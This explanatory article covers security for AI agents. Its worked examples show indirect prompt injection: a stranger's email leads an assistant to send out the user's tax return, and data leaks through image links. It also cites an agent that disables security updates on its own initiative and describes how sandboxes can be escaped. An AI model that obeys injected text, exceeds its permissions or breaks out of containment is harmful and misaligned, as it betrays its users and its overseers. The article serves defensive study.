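# Secure-by-design AI agents, and how to tell being safer from feeling safer

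## What is an AI agent, and what would make one secure by design?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. The tools may search the web, run code, open files, query a database or send mail. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from taking in material that almost anybody could have written and acting with its owner's permissions, a combination that security engineers have long tried to avoid.

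"Secure by design" is an older software engineering term for a product whose security follows from its structure and does not depend on the user hardening it later. The term fits AI agents awkwardly because a statistical model picks the agent's next action, and engineers cannot work out from the model's construction what it will do with every possible input.

### The loop

An agent has four parts. The model takes in text and continues it; on its own it cannot open a file or send anything. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. The tools are the functions the harness can run, and the context is all the text the harness passes to the model at a given moment.

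Suppose an assistant can read a user's incoming email, open the user's files and send mail, and the user asks it to go through the morning's messages and answer anything urgent. The harness assembles a context from the maker's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, and the model continues that text with a tool call. As the security firm NCC Group explains in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a tool call is typically structured text that gives the name of a function and its arguments. The harness parses the call and decides whether to allow it. If it does, it fetches the messages and adds them to the end of the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. If a colleague needs some figures before noon, the next call might open a spreadsheet. The harness adds the contents to the context, and the model's next call sends a reply. The loop stops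 when the model produces a message to the user and no further tool call.

So the model only proposes actions in text, and the harness does everything that has an effect outside. After a few passes, the email assistant's context holds text from its maker, the user, a colleague and anyone else who sent an email, and these sources warrant very different levels of trust. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests from a less trusted side need checking. In the email assistant, that line falls inside the context, where there is no code to do the checking.

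### How an email becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, document or email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and synthetic applications they built. Other attacks they thought possible included one on an assistant much like the one above, which reads emails containing instructions, accesses personal data and sends emails accordingly.

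Suppose a stranger sent one of the morning's messages. Below a dull paragraph about invoices, the stranger asks the assistant to find the user's latest tax return and send it to a given address for verification. The harness fetches the message and appends it to the context. The model continues the text, and the continuation may now include a call that opens the tax return. If it does, the harness runs the call, because the assistant is allowed to open files. The next call sends the file, and the harness runs that too, because the assistant is allowed to send mail. The assistant routinely performs each of these steps for its user, so the attack required no stolen password and no bug in the usual sense.

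The cause is how a model receives its input. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that instructions and content are "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the small chunks of text that a model processes. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who says that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction and "there is only ever 'next token'".

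Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, but the analogy is useful mainly for showing how the two attacks differ. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. The maker can put markers around each email and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are more text in the same sequence, and training determines how strongly they influence the output. They make an attack less likely to work but not impossible, and the attacker can keep trying new phrasings. The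 NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) therefore treats injection as a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove. Some newer architectures create the missing separation outside the model by keeping untrusted text away from whatever chooses the actions.

Users may not notice the malicious text. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a web page could steer Bing's chat even when it was invisible to the person viewing the page. They also describe injections hidden in images, encoded injections, and short injections that make the model fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. If the assistant keeps a memory between sessions, an injection copied into that memory can outlast the conversation. Because an email assistant both reads and sends messages, an email written in plain English can in principle act as a computer worm by making the assistant forward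 it to other users' assistants.

Indirect injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing output that its maker forbids. In the tax-return case, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Willison complains that developers who confuse injection with jailbreaking dismiss it as a problem that embarrasses someone else.

### Three sources of risk

An agent can do harm because an outside attacker manipulates it, because its user misuses it, or because the model misbehaves on its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other national agencies issued in May 2026, gives an example of each. In the first, a phishing email carries a prompt that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the second, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up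 the firewall logs. In the third, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots.

These call for partly different remedies. When an insider misuses the agent, the model does exactly what its user requested, so the harness has to hold the agent to that user's rights. When the model is hijacked or mistaken, the harm reaches the tools through the model's output, so a rule in the harness that limits what a hijacked model can do also limits what a mistaken one can do.

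Security engineers would call a hijacked agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 note by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permissions and not those of the user, who had no right to change the file.

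Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that grants access to one particular object. If the user had been required to supply a capability for the output file with the request, the trick would have failed, because no user had one for the billing file. The email assistant resembles the compiler because it holds the user's authority and takes suggestions from strangers. But Hardy's solution is hard to apply directly here, because each request must arrive with its own authority. Once the user's request and the stranger's email have merged into one context, the harness cannot determine on whose behalf the model produced a given call.

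### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb for data theft is that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outward. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. It gives an attacker everything needed for exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. The email assistant has all three capabilities because it can read private files and old messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail.

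Removing any one of the three stops the tax-return attack, but outward communication is hard to remove. An assistant that cannot send mail can still leak data by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found this kind of exfiltration, and reports that the vendors usually responded by blocking the outward route. He is much less hopeful about users who connect tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor controls the combination. Even a single connector can supply the whole trifecta. One for the code-hosting service GitHub could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish the result in a pull request.

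Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, called the rule a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He pointed to research in which attacks succeeded with only two of the properties present. Such attacks could work when the attacker's aim is something other than theft. For example, an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can delete messages could empty an inbox without communicating with anyone.

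### Design principles from 1975

People have hoped to make systems secure through their structure since at least 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were writing about machines shared by many users. They reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all found ways to reach forbidden information, and that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. Five of them apply most directly to agents.

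*Least privilege* requires every program and every user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. The email assistant's job changes with every request, so a fixed set of privileges broad enough for all requests is too broad for nearly every one. The natural counterpart is to grant privileges for each task. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the harness lets the model read that mail but gives it no access to the files or the sending tool.

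*Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. In an agent, the harness has to check every tool call and its arguments, not only the first call of each kind. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents don't meet this requirement, for the same reason that Hardy's solution failed. The harness can establish that a call came from the model, but not whether the user's words or a stranger's led to it.

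*Fail-safe defaults* means denying any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. The harness keeps a list of addresses the assistant may write to and blocks email to all others, instead of keeping a list of known bad addresses. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a legitimate address is missing from the permitted list, the email is blocked and the user complains the same day, whereas an email to a bad address missing from a forbidden list goes out and very likely nobody notices.

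*Economy of mechanism* means keeping a design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary users do not try the forbidden paths, so ordinary use does not reveal errors in protection, and somebody has to find them by inspecting the design line by line. This is possible for a fifty-line permission check but not for a neural network with billions of parameters, which is a strong reason to put enforcement in the harness rather than the model.

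*Psychological acceptability* requires an interface easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly, and a mechanism that matches their own idea of what needs protecting. A permission like "May write to people in your address book" matches that idea. Users will make errors if they instead have to translate it into settings named after internal functions.

The remaining three are open design, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Open design means that security must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret, which rules out a defence that fails once somebody learns the wording of the maker's instructions. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to unlock something, even where one might be enough. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on.

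Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings", and did not regard them as a checklist. In their view, a violation is a symptom of potential trouble that deserves a careful review. The drawback is that two experts who apply the principles may reach very different results, as *The Security Principles of Saltzer and Schroeder*, an essay on the security engineer Adam Shostack's website, notes. Least privilege, for example, could mean running a program as a normal user, or it could also require a restricted environment, or further segmentation inside that. One maker of email assistants could grant access to the whole inbox and another only to today's messages, and both could say that they had followed the principle.

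### The maker's responsibility

The 1975 principles concern mechanisms. Official guidance from 2023 added the question of who should be responsible for them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* in April of that year and a longer edition in October. The guidance defines a secure-by-design product as one built so that it "reasonably protects" against malicious actors trying to gain access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies treat secure by default as a form of secure by design, in which protective settings are on when the product arrives, at no extra charge.

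The October edition has three principles for manufacturers:

- Take ownership of customers' security outcomes, so that the burden does not fall solely on the customer.
- Embrace radical transparency and accountability, for instance with complete and accurate notices of vulnerabilities.
- Build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals, with senior executives treating security as a business priority.

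The first of these matters most. Manufacturers often ship products with convenient but risky settings, along with a hardening guide that explains how customers can make the product safer. CISA and its partners object that these guides can be hard to find, hard to apply and sometimes ineffective even when followed faithfully. They also object that this approach leaves millions of customers to repeat the same work. They say the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products", and they want manufacturers to measure results in the field as well as their own effort and investment.

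The agencies explicitly apply the three principles to AI systems, while allowing that some practices may need modification. For the email assistant, the first principle would mean that the maker cannot ship it with every tool enabled and only a help page about prompt injection. The principle is less clear when a user assembles an agent from four suppliers' parts, because each supplier can truthfully say that its own part does not contain the trifecta. The maker of the harness is probably the one who can take responsibility for the outcome, if anyone can, because the harness can at least detect the combination and refuse it by default.

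### Applying the old principles to agents

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that developers should explicitly adopt the classical security principles when they deploy agents at scale. They draw on earlier problems caused by mixing code and data. When computers stored both in the same memory, programs could modify themselves or each other, and the web was open to injection attacks for a similar reason. The 1975 principles helped engineers deal with both problems. Agents blur code and data again, yet Zhang and colleagues think the emerging standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another deal mainly with authentication, transport and authorisation, and give less attention to models that follow whatever instructions they receive.

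They pick out least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability, and add defence in depth, the later principle that several different layers should protect the same thing. A framework called AgentSandbox illustrates the proposal. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never communicates with the outside world. For each task the system creates an ephemeral agent, a fresh instance of the model that deals with outside services and lasts only until the task ends. A "data minimiser" decides which parts of the profile the ephemeral agent receives, a firewall checks all traffic between it and the outside, and a response filter screens its results before they return to the persistent agent. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note instructing the agent to pay an attacker $500. An undefended agent might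 pay. In AgentSandbox the note has to get past the firewall, and even then it reaches only the ephemeral agent, which holds little of the user's information and is discarded after the task.

Zhang and colleagues report that the framework stayed useful in their tests while substantially reducing privacy risks. Its firewall is a deterministic control, a rule in ordinary code that gives the same answer whatever the model's output. Its data minimiser works from policies that the system encodes as prompts and refines by trial and feedback, so it is a probabilistic defence, one that catches most attacks but misses some. The system automates these policies for psychological acceptability, since few users would write them by hand, but this returns part of the enforcement of least privilege to a component that nobody can inspect line by line.

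### The compromised-model test

A more precise criterion than "follows the principles" is whether the security property the maker claims would still hold if the model did whatever an attacker wanted.

Practitioners already recommend something close to this supposition. NCC Group advises engineers to treat any model exposed to input that an attacker might control as an agent of that attacker. The NCSC equates the possible impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. That worst case is the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do under an attacker's full control.

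Suppose the maker of the email assistant claims that it never sends a file to a stranger. The claim fails the test if it relies on a line in the standing instructions or on special training, even though training may make real attacks succeed less often. If the harness blocks every recipient who isn't in the user's address book, the claim passes, because an attacker with complete control of the model can still write only to people the user knows. The claim is narrow, though, because the attacker could send the tax return to everyone in the address book, and might be in it too. The test also assumes that the harness is sound, so it doesn't protect against a bug in the check itself.

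The answer for AgentSandbox is mixed. A hijacked ephemeral agent cannot leak data it never received, which is a structural gain, but the learned minimiser determines how much it receives. Its results also go back to a persistent agent that holds the whole profile, through a filter that may miss hostile text.

No design can guarantee some security properties. Greshake and colleagues warned that injected text could make a model summarise an email wrongly. No rule in the harness can guarantee a truthful summary of hostile mail, because the model itself writes the summary, so only probabilistic defences are available. For such cases, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

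This is a strict reading of "secure by design", and official guidance uses the phrase more broadly. CISA and its partners ask for reasonable protection and several layers of defence, and they expect that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities". ASD's ACSC and its partners list Secure by Design alongside defence in depth, monitoring and incident response. An email assistant with careful threat modelling, safe defaults, a good injection filter and a maker who answers for failures could fairly be called secure by design in this broader sense, even if a well-phrased email could still make it leak a file. Under the strict reading, the maker could not claim that files are safe from strangers by design.

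## Why can a system feel safer without being safer?

Suppose the maker of the email assistant adds a filter that scans messages for injected instructions, a dialog that asks the user to confirm each outgoing email, and a shield icon beside the inbox. The user will probably feel safer, but their actual safety depends on how attackers respond, which the user sees little of, and on what the assistant is allowed to do from then on, which the user may not think about.

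### Feeling and reality

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has long complained that the word "security" covers two different things, a reality and a feeling. *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (Schneier, 2008) describes the reality as mathematical, because it depends on the probability of various risks and on how well countermeasures work. Insurers routinely calculate it for burglary. The feeling depends on how a person reacts to the risks and countermeasures, and it can be right or wrong.

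A user's sense of security and the assistant's actual protection can combine in four ways. Users who feel secure with a well-protected assistant, or worry about a badly protected one, have an accurate picture and will probably make sensible decisions. Users who worry about a well-protected assistant may give up useful features unnecessarily. Those who feel secure with a badly protected one may take risks such as connecting it to company accounts.

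Schneier thinks that people's feelings about safety match reality most of the time and err in fairly predictable ways. People tend to play down risks that are familiar, that they chose themselves or that come with a benefit. An assistant that someone chose, uses every day and finds helpful fits that description rather well. People can also misjudge how severe or likely a risk is, what a countermeasure costs and how well it works. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, singles out misjudging how well a countermeasure works as the mistake that a lack of information can always explain.

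Schneier calls measures aimed mainly at making people feel safer "security theatre". *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward that put radio tags on babies' ankles to prevent abduction. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, and Schneier thought the tags were there primarily to reassure mothers. He still defended them, because mothers were more afraid than the facts warranted and a cheap tag brought their fear closer to the actual risk. He makes much the same argument for tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe but which calmed an exaggerated fear in the 1980s.

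Two years later he used a harsher definition. Theatre, as quoted in Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009), makes people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". An example is guards checking photo ID in office lobbies. The earlier definition suits AI agents better, because few of their safeguards are useless. Even a poor injection filter catches some attacks, so its maker can truthfully say it helps, but the user still doesn't know how much.

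*Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report of one of Schneier's talks, describes an objection from the audience that reassured people will still feel safe if the real situation gets worse, and so will underestimate the new threat. This could easily happen with an email assistant. A shield icon may be fair reassurance while the assistant only summarises newsletters, but it looks the same after an update lets the assistant open files and send mail.

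### What "safer" means

To check whether a change made an agent safer, one needs a definition that doesn't mention how anyone feels. A common one is expected loss over a fixed period, such as a year:

*expected loss = the sum, over all attack paths, of attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

An attack path is a way to reach the agent and make it do harm, such as a hostile email that results in a stolen file. A change makes the agent safer if it reduces the total number of attack paths.

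Suppose strangers send the assistant 1,000 hostile emails a year, 1% of them work, and each success costs the user $1,000. The user can expect ten successful attacks and a loss of $10,000 a year. The maker then adds a safeguard that cuts the chance of success to 0.2%. If nothing else changes, the user can expect two successful attacks and a loss of $2,000 a year.

The operator is pleased and connects the assistant to the contracts and the payment system, so each incident can now do ten times as much damage. Two incidents at $10,000 each cost $20,000. The safeguard works as advertised and incidents have fallen by 80%, but the expected loss is double what it was before anyone installed it.

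A safeguard that divides an attack's chance of success by five offsets up to a fivefold increase in the damage from each successful attack, provided that the number of attempts stays the same. To make this comparison, the operator needs to know only how much each factor has changed, not the dollar figures.

Measuring safety also requires adding up the expected damage from every attack path. In the example with narrower access, strangers might also reach the assistant through shared documents, which the new safeguard doesn't check. If they make 100 attempts a year that way, each with a 1% chance of success and $1,000 of damage per success, the safeguard cuts the total expected damage from $11,000 to $3,000 a year. But if half of the email attempts move to shared documents, the total rises to $7,000. An operator who measured only the email path would then report a 90% reduction, from $10,000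 to $1,000, when the total had fallen by a little over a third.

Expected loss is an average, so it treats a hundred losses of $1,000 the same as one of $100,000, although the single large loss might put a small firm out of business. The chance of success is also a guess unless someone has tested it, and it changes as attackers learn. An operator should therefore look at the worst case, the blast radius, alongside the average. Still, to calculate even a rough expected loss, the operator has to write down the damage, which a falling attack success rate doesn't measure.

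### Risk compensation

When people respond to a protection by taking more risk, economists and psychologists call it risk compensation. The best-known argument for it is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which compared American road deaths with what engineers had predicted from mandatory safety equipment such as seat belts. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had offset almost all of the safety gain. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

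Researchers have disputed this ever since. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat-belt use in the US reduced deaths overall, though by less than official estimates, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others more. So people don't always cancel out a gain in safety by taking more risks. The seat-belt evidence also doesn't apply directly to agents, because a driver can only drive so much faster, whereas an operator can give an agent ten times as much access in an afternoon and usually has a business reason to do it.

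Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar pattern in its own deployments. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage "only grows as capabilities and access expand". It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

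This case has the same structure as the worked example, but Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the product of the two factors, so readers can't tell from the post whether Anthropic's expected loss has risen or fallen. The wider access also isn't clearly risk compensation in Peltzman's sense. Anthropic mainly explains it by saying that agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so not using them means giving up more. Anthropic would presumably have wanted to give them more access even if the safeguards had improved more slowly.

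Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic says that a tight perimeter lets an operator relax oversight, and it supplies a container for its coding tool so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action. Operators who use it this way are deliberately trading oversight for containment. The trade may be a good one, but the net gain in safety is what the container adds minus what the lost oversight provided.

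### When wider access is worth the risk

An operator may reasonably accept a higher expected loss. Schneier points out that after the attacks of September 2001, grounding every aircraft was the sure way to prevent another hijacking, but nobody would accept that for long. He thinks people should ask whether a measure is a good trade-off, and that "Is this effective against the threat?" is the wrong question.

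In the worked example, once the safeguard exists, the operator can keep it and leave the access as it was, for an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Adding the new access raises that loss to $20,000, so the access has to be worth more than $18,000 a year. The operator might put the threshold at only $10,000 by comparing the $20,000 with the original loss of $10,000, but that original loss was without the safeguard. If the new access saves $50,000 of staff time, the operator should probably add it, unless a narrower permission would save nearly as much.

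A good average outcome doesn't justify deploying an agent if one bad day could ruin the firm. Anthropic uses the environment an agent runs in to put a hard limit on the damage it can do, then allows the agent to do more within that limit. It also says that in April 2026 it decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the blast radius too high.

The added risk can also fall on people the safety measure doesn't protect. Peltzman worried partly about pedestrians, who got no benefit from seat belts. For an email assistant, the people in that position are everyone who has written to its user. Their addresses, contracts and medical details are in the mailbox, and they had no say in connecting it to an agent. A trade-off that looks good for the operator can look much worse when their losses are counted.

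None of this makes the system safer. The operator has accepted more risk in exchange for something useful, which is defensible as long as nobody calls it a security improvement.

### Why safeguards accumulate

Operators often don't discover that a security measure doesn't help, so they keep it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why. People can observe that a system is insecure when somebody breaks into it, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system without incidents may be secure, or its first incident may not have happened yet.

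Nobody can refute a claim of the form "you aren't secure unless you do X". The counterexample would have to be a secure system that doesn't do X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, since somebody could guess his password tomorrow.

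The weaker claim that X improves security looks easier to test because we can compare people who do X with people who don't, but it is still hard to refute. If those who do X suffer less harm, the claim has support. If there is no difference, its defenders can offer several explanations, each of which is sometimes true. X may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for the moment. Or the attack may be so rare that a difference would show up only among millions of users.

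New information can therefore justify adding a security measure but never removing one, so the list grows. Herley's example is password advice. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts, with a different random password of moderate strength for each, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. He also cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice to users mattered most, and without testable claims they had no common way to rank it.

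The same thing could easily happen to the email assistant. After each published attack, the maker adds a warning, a scanner or another line in the standing instructions. Nobody can show that any of them is unnecessary, so they all stay, and a product with twelve protections sounds safer than one with four. Some of them also use up the user's attention, as approval prompts do.

Herley argues that nobody gets feedback on whether such measures work, not that they are worthless. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. The claim "Every assistant needs an injection filter" includes no such conditions. It could be restated as "When we send these 500 hostile emails, the assistant will leak fewer files with the filter than without it," which a test could show to be false.

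Claims that a measure is *sufficient* are easier to test, because one successful attack refutes them. If a maker promises that no email will go to an address outside the user's address book, whatever the model outputs, a single such email proves the promise false. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a similar view, drawing on Popper's philosophy of science and Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics to argue that claims of security should develop through counterexamples. This is another reason to prefer the compromised-model test to a count of safeguards, since the test requires a claim that an attacker can disprove.

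### The market for lemons

Competition can reward the makers of better-protected agents only if buyers can recognise those agents. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Only the seller knows whether a car is a lemon, so the buyer offers a price between the value of a good car and that of a lemon. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the share of lemons on the market rises. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the argument to security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Customers can't easily tell a good security product from a bad one, so they have little reason to pay more for the good one.

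Suppose buyers would pay $20 a month for an email assistant with strong protection and $10 for one with weak protection. They can't tell which is which and guess that half the products are of each kind, so they offer $15. If strong protection costs $17 a month to provide, its maker loses money and either withdraws the product or weakens it. Buyers eventually notice that the remaining assistants have weak protection and offer $10. Any maker can add a shield icon for almost nothing, so buyers can't rely on the icon to identify strong protection.

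The argument assumes that sellers know what they are selling. The weblog Financial Cryptography (2007), in a critique of Schneier's essay on the psychology of security, claimed that neither buyers nor sellers know enough about security to make rational decisions. That seems at least as plausible for agents, because a maker can test only for attacks that someone has thought of. Sellers' ignorance would also make the problem harder to fix, because the transparency that CISA and its partners ask of manufacturers helps buyers much less when a maker sincerely believes its filter works than when it is hiding a known weakness.

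### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People need enough experience to correct a false feeling of security. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, compares a burglar alarm with an antiterrorism system. If the alarm is useless, society finds out fairly quickly, because burglaries are common and people can watch the crime rate. But nobody can tell whether the antiterrorism system worked if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced.

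Operators of agents can get even less feedback than that, because a successful attack may go unnoticed. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. In the tax-return attack on the email assistant, the log would contain an entry for opening a file and another for sending an email, among many similar entries from the user's own requests that week.

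Even an operator who notices every successful attack can draw the wrong conclusion from a quiet period. In the worked example, the assistant receives about 250 hostile emails in three months. When each email has a 1% chance of success, the chance of a quarter without incidents is about 8%. After the operator installs the safeguard and widens the assistant's access, each email has a 0.2% chance of success, and the chance of a quiet quarter rises to about 61%. The operator will probably take a quiet quarter as confirmation that the safeguard works. But the expected loss has doubled, and most of it now comes from a few expensive incidents that usually won't happen during a short trial.

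### Confidence in code written with AI

Few experiments have measured both how secure something is and how secure people feel it is. The best known is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. It studied people writing code with an AI assistant, not operators protecting an agent, but it shows how to measure the gap. The researchers gave programmers short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. They randomly assigned two-thirds to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and the rest to work without one. Everyone could search the web. After exclusions there were 47 participants, 33 with the assistant and 14 without, and most were students.

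Two raters then judged each solution. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. On four of the remaining five, fewer participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution:

| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict file access to one directory | 12% | 29% |
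| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, had mixed results. In the database task the assistant often wrote code that was open to SQL injection.

After the tasks, participants rated how secure they believed their solutions were. The group with the assistant gave higher ratings on average for every task. In the encryption task, participants who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, while those who wrote insecure code without the assistant rated theirs 2.0. One participant with the assistant, unsure about a property of the key, decided to "trust my AI for now". Within the assistant group, participants with secure solutions trusted the assistant less than those with insecure ones.

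These results come from a small sample. In the signing task, the difference is between one person in 33 and three in 14. Some comparisons on single tasks were statistically significant, but when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold of p < 0.05 (p = 0.056). The results are suggestive evidence of less secure code and somewhat misplaced confidence, and the model tested is now several generations old.

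Other experiments have had mixed results on the security of the code. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes the findings as fragmented and varying with study design. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a linked list in C and found that Codex raised the rate of critical security bugs by 10% at most. In a study of 25 students and professionals, Asare and colleagues found that GitHub's Copilot improved security, but only on the more complex problems.

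The closest recent comparison is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), in which 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. The developers knew the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped a great deal in getting the code to work. On the Gmail task, 91% succeeded with it and 45% without. It made no significant difference to security, and none of the implementations the researchers analysed was fully secure.

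Most developers were still confident that their code was secure. Across both tasks, developers said their solution was insecure only eight times when they had worked without Copilot and three times when they had worked with it, a difference that was also not significant. Mousavi and colleagues therefore confirm that developers overestimate the security of their code, but not that the assistant causes this, because developers also did so when they worked without it.

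A system may feel safer partly because it works. Developers see immediately that the code does its job, while a missing security check produces no error. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. When the researchers later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol. It corrected only 42% of cases where the code failed to check the server's name, and it left several flaws in the Gmail task untouched. Interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest that developers who use AI increasingly leave security to the review stage. If they skip the review because the program already runs, its ordinary behaviour won't reveal what they missed.

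## What does a working sandbox protect, and what still gets through it?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Of the usual protections for agents, it comes closest to passing the compromised-model test, because ordinary code enforces its limits whatever the model outputs. An operator with a good sandbox therefore has good reason to expect protection from some kinds of harm, but not from others.

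An attacker who controls the email assistant's model could try to break out of the sandbox and take over the user's computer, or stay inside and use the files and mail account the user connected. A stronger sandbox makes it harder to break out, but it doesn't change what the assistant can do with the access its user gave it.

### From a process sandbox to a separate computer

A harness can protect some tools just by checking each call. A call to send mail, for example, shows the recipient and the message. Checking calls works badly when the agent writes and runs its own programs. NVIDIA's AI red team (specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses) explains why in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026). Once the harness has started a program, it can't monitor or control what that program starts in turn, so attackers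 can use a permitted command to run a forbidden one. Operating system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the machine's memory, files and network. Programs can't use these directly and have to ask the kernel through system calls. A bug in how the kernel handles those calls can give a program control of the whole machine. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach, where the host is the machine the sandbox runs on.

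| Isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an attacker must defeat to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and often many readable files | The sandbox's rules or the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | The container's settings or the kernel |
| User-space kernel | The host kernel, but only through a substitute kernel | The substitute and then the host kernel |
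| MicroVM | The processor, and a hypervisor with few virtual devices | The hypervisor or the code behind the virtual devices |
| Full virtual machine | The processor, and a hypervisor with more virtual devices | The same kinds of code, but more of it |
| Separate computer | Perhaps a network and some accounts | A service or account that the other computer can reach |

A process sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the user's machine and restricts which paths and network addresses they can use. macOS has one called Seatbelt, and Linux users often use bubblewrap. These are fast and easy to set up, but the agent's code still makes system calls to the host's own kernel. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation system, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". If the program needs a very broad system call, it may also be impossible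 to write a filter that is both strict and usable.

Containers give a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of their isolation as "setup dependent". An operator can strengthen it by removing administrator powers, making the container's main file system read-only and cutting off the network, or weaken it by mounting a home directory that contains passwords.

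gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in the language Go that reimplements a large part of Linux. If a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host kernel isn't involved at all. When the Sentry does need something from the host, it makes its own system calls from a short permitted list. To get out, an attacker has to exploit the Sentry and then the host kernel, and the two share no code.

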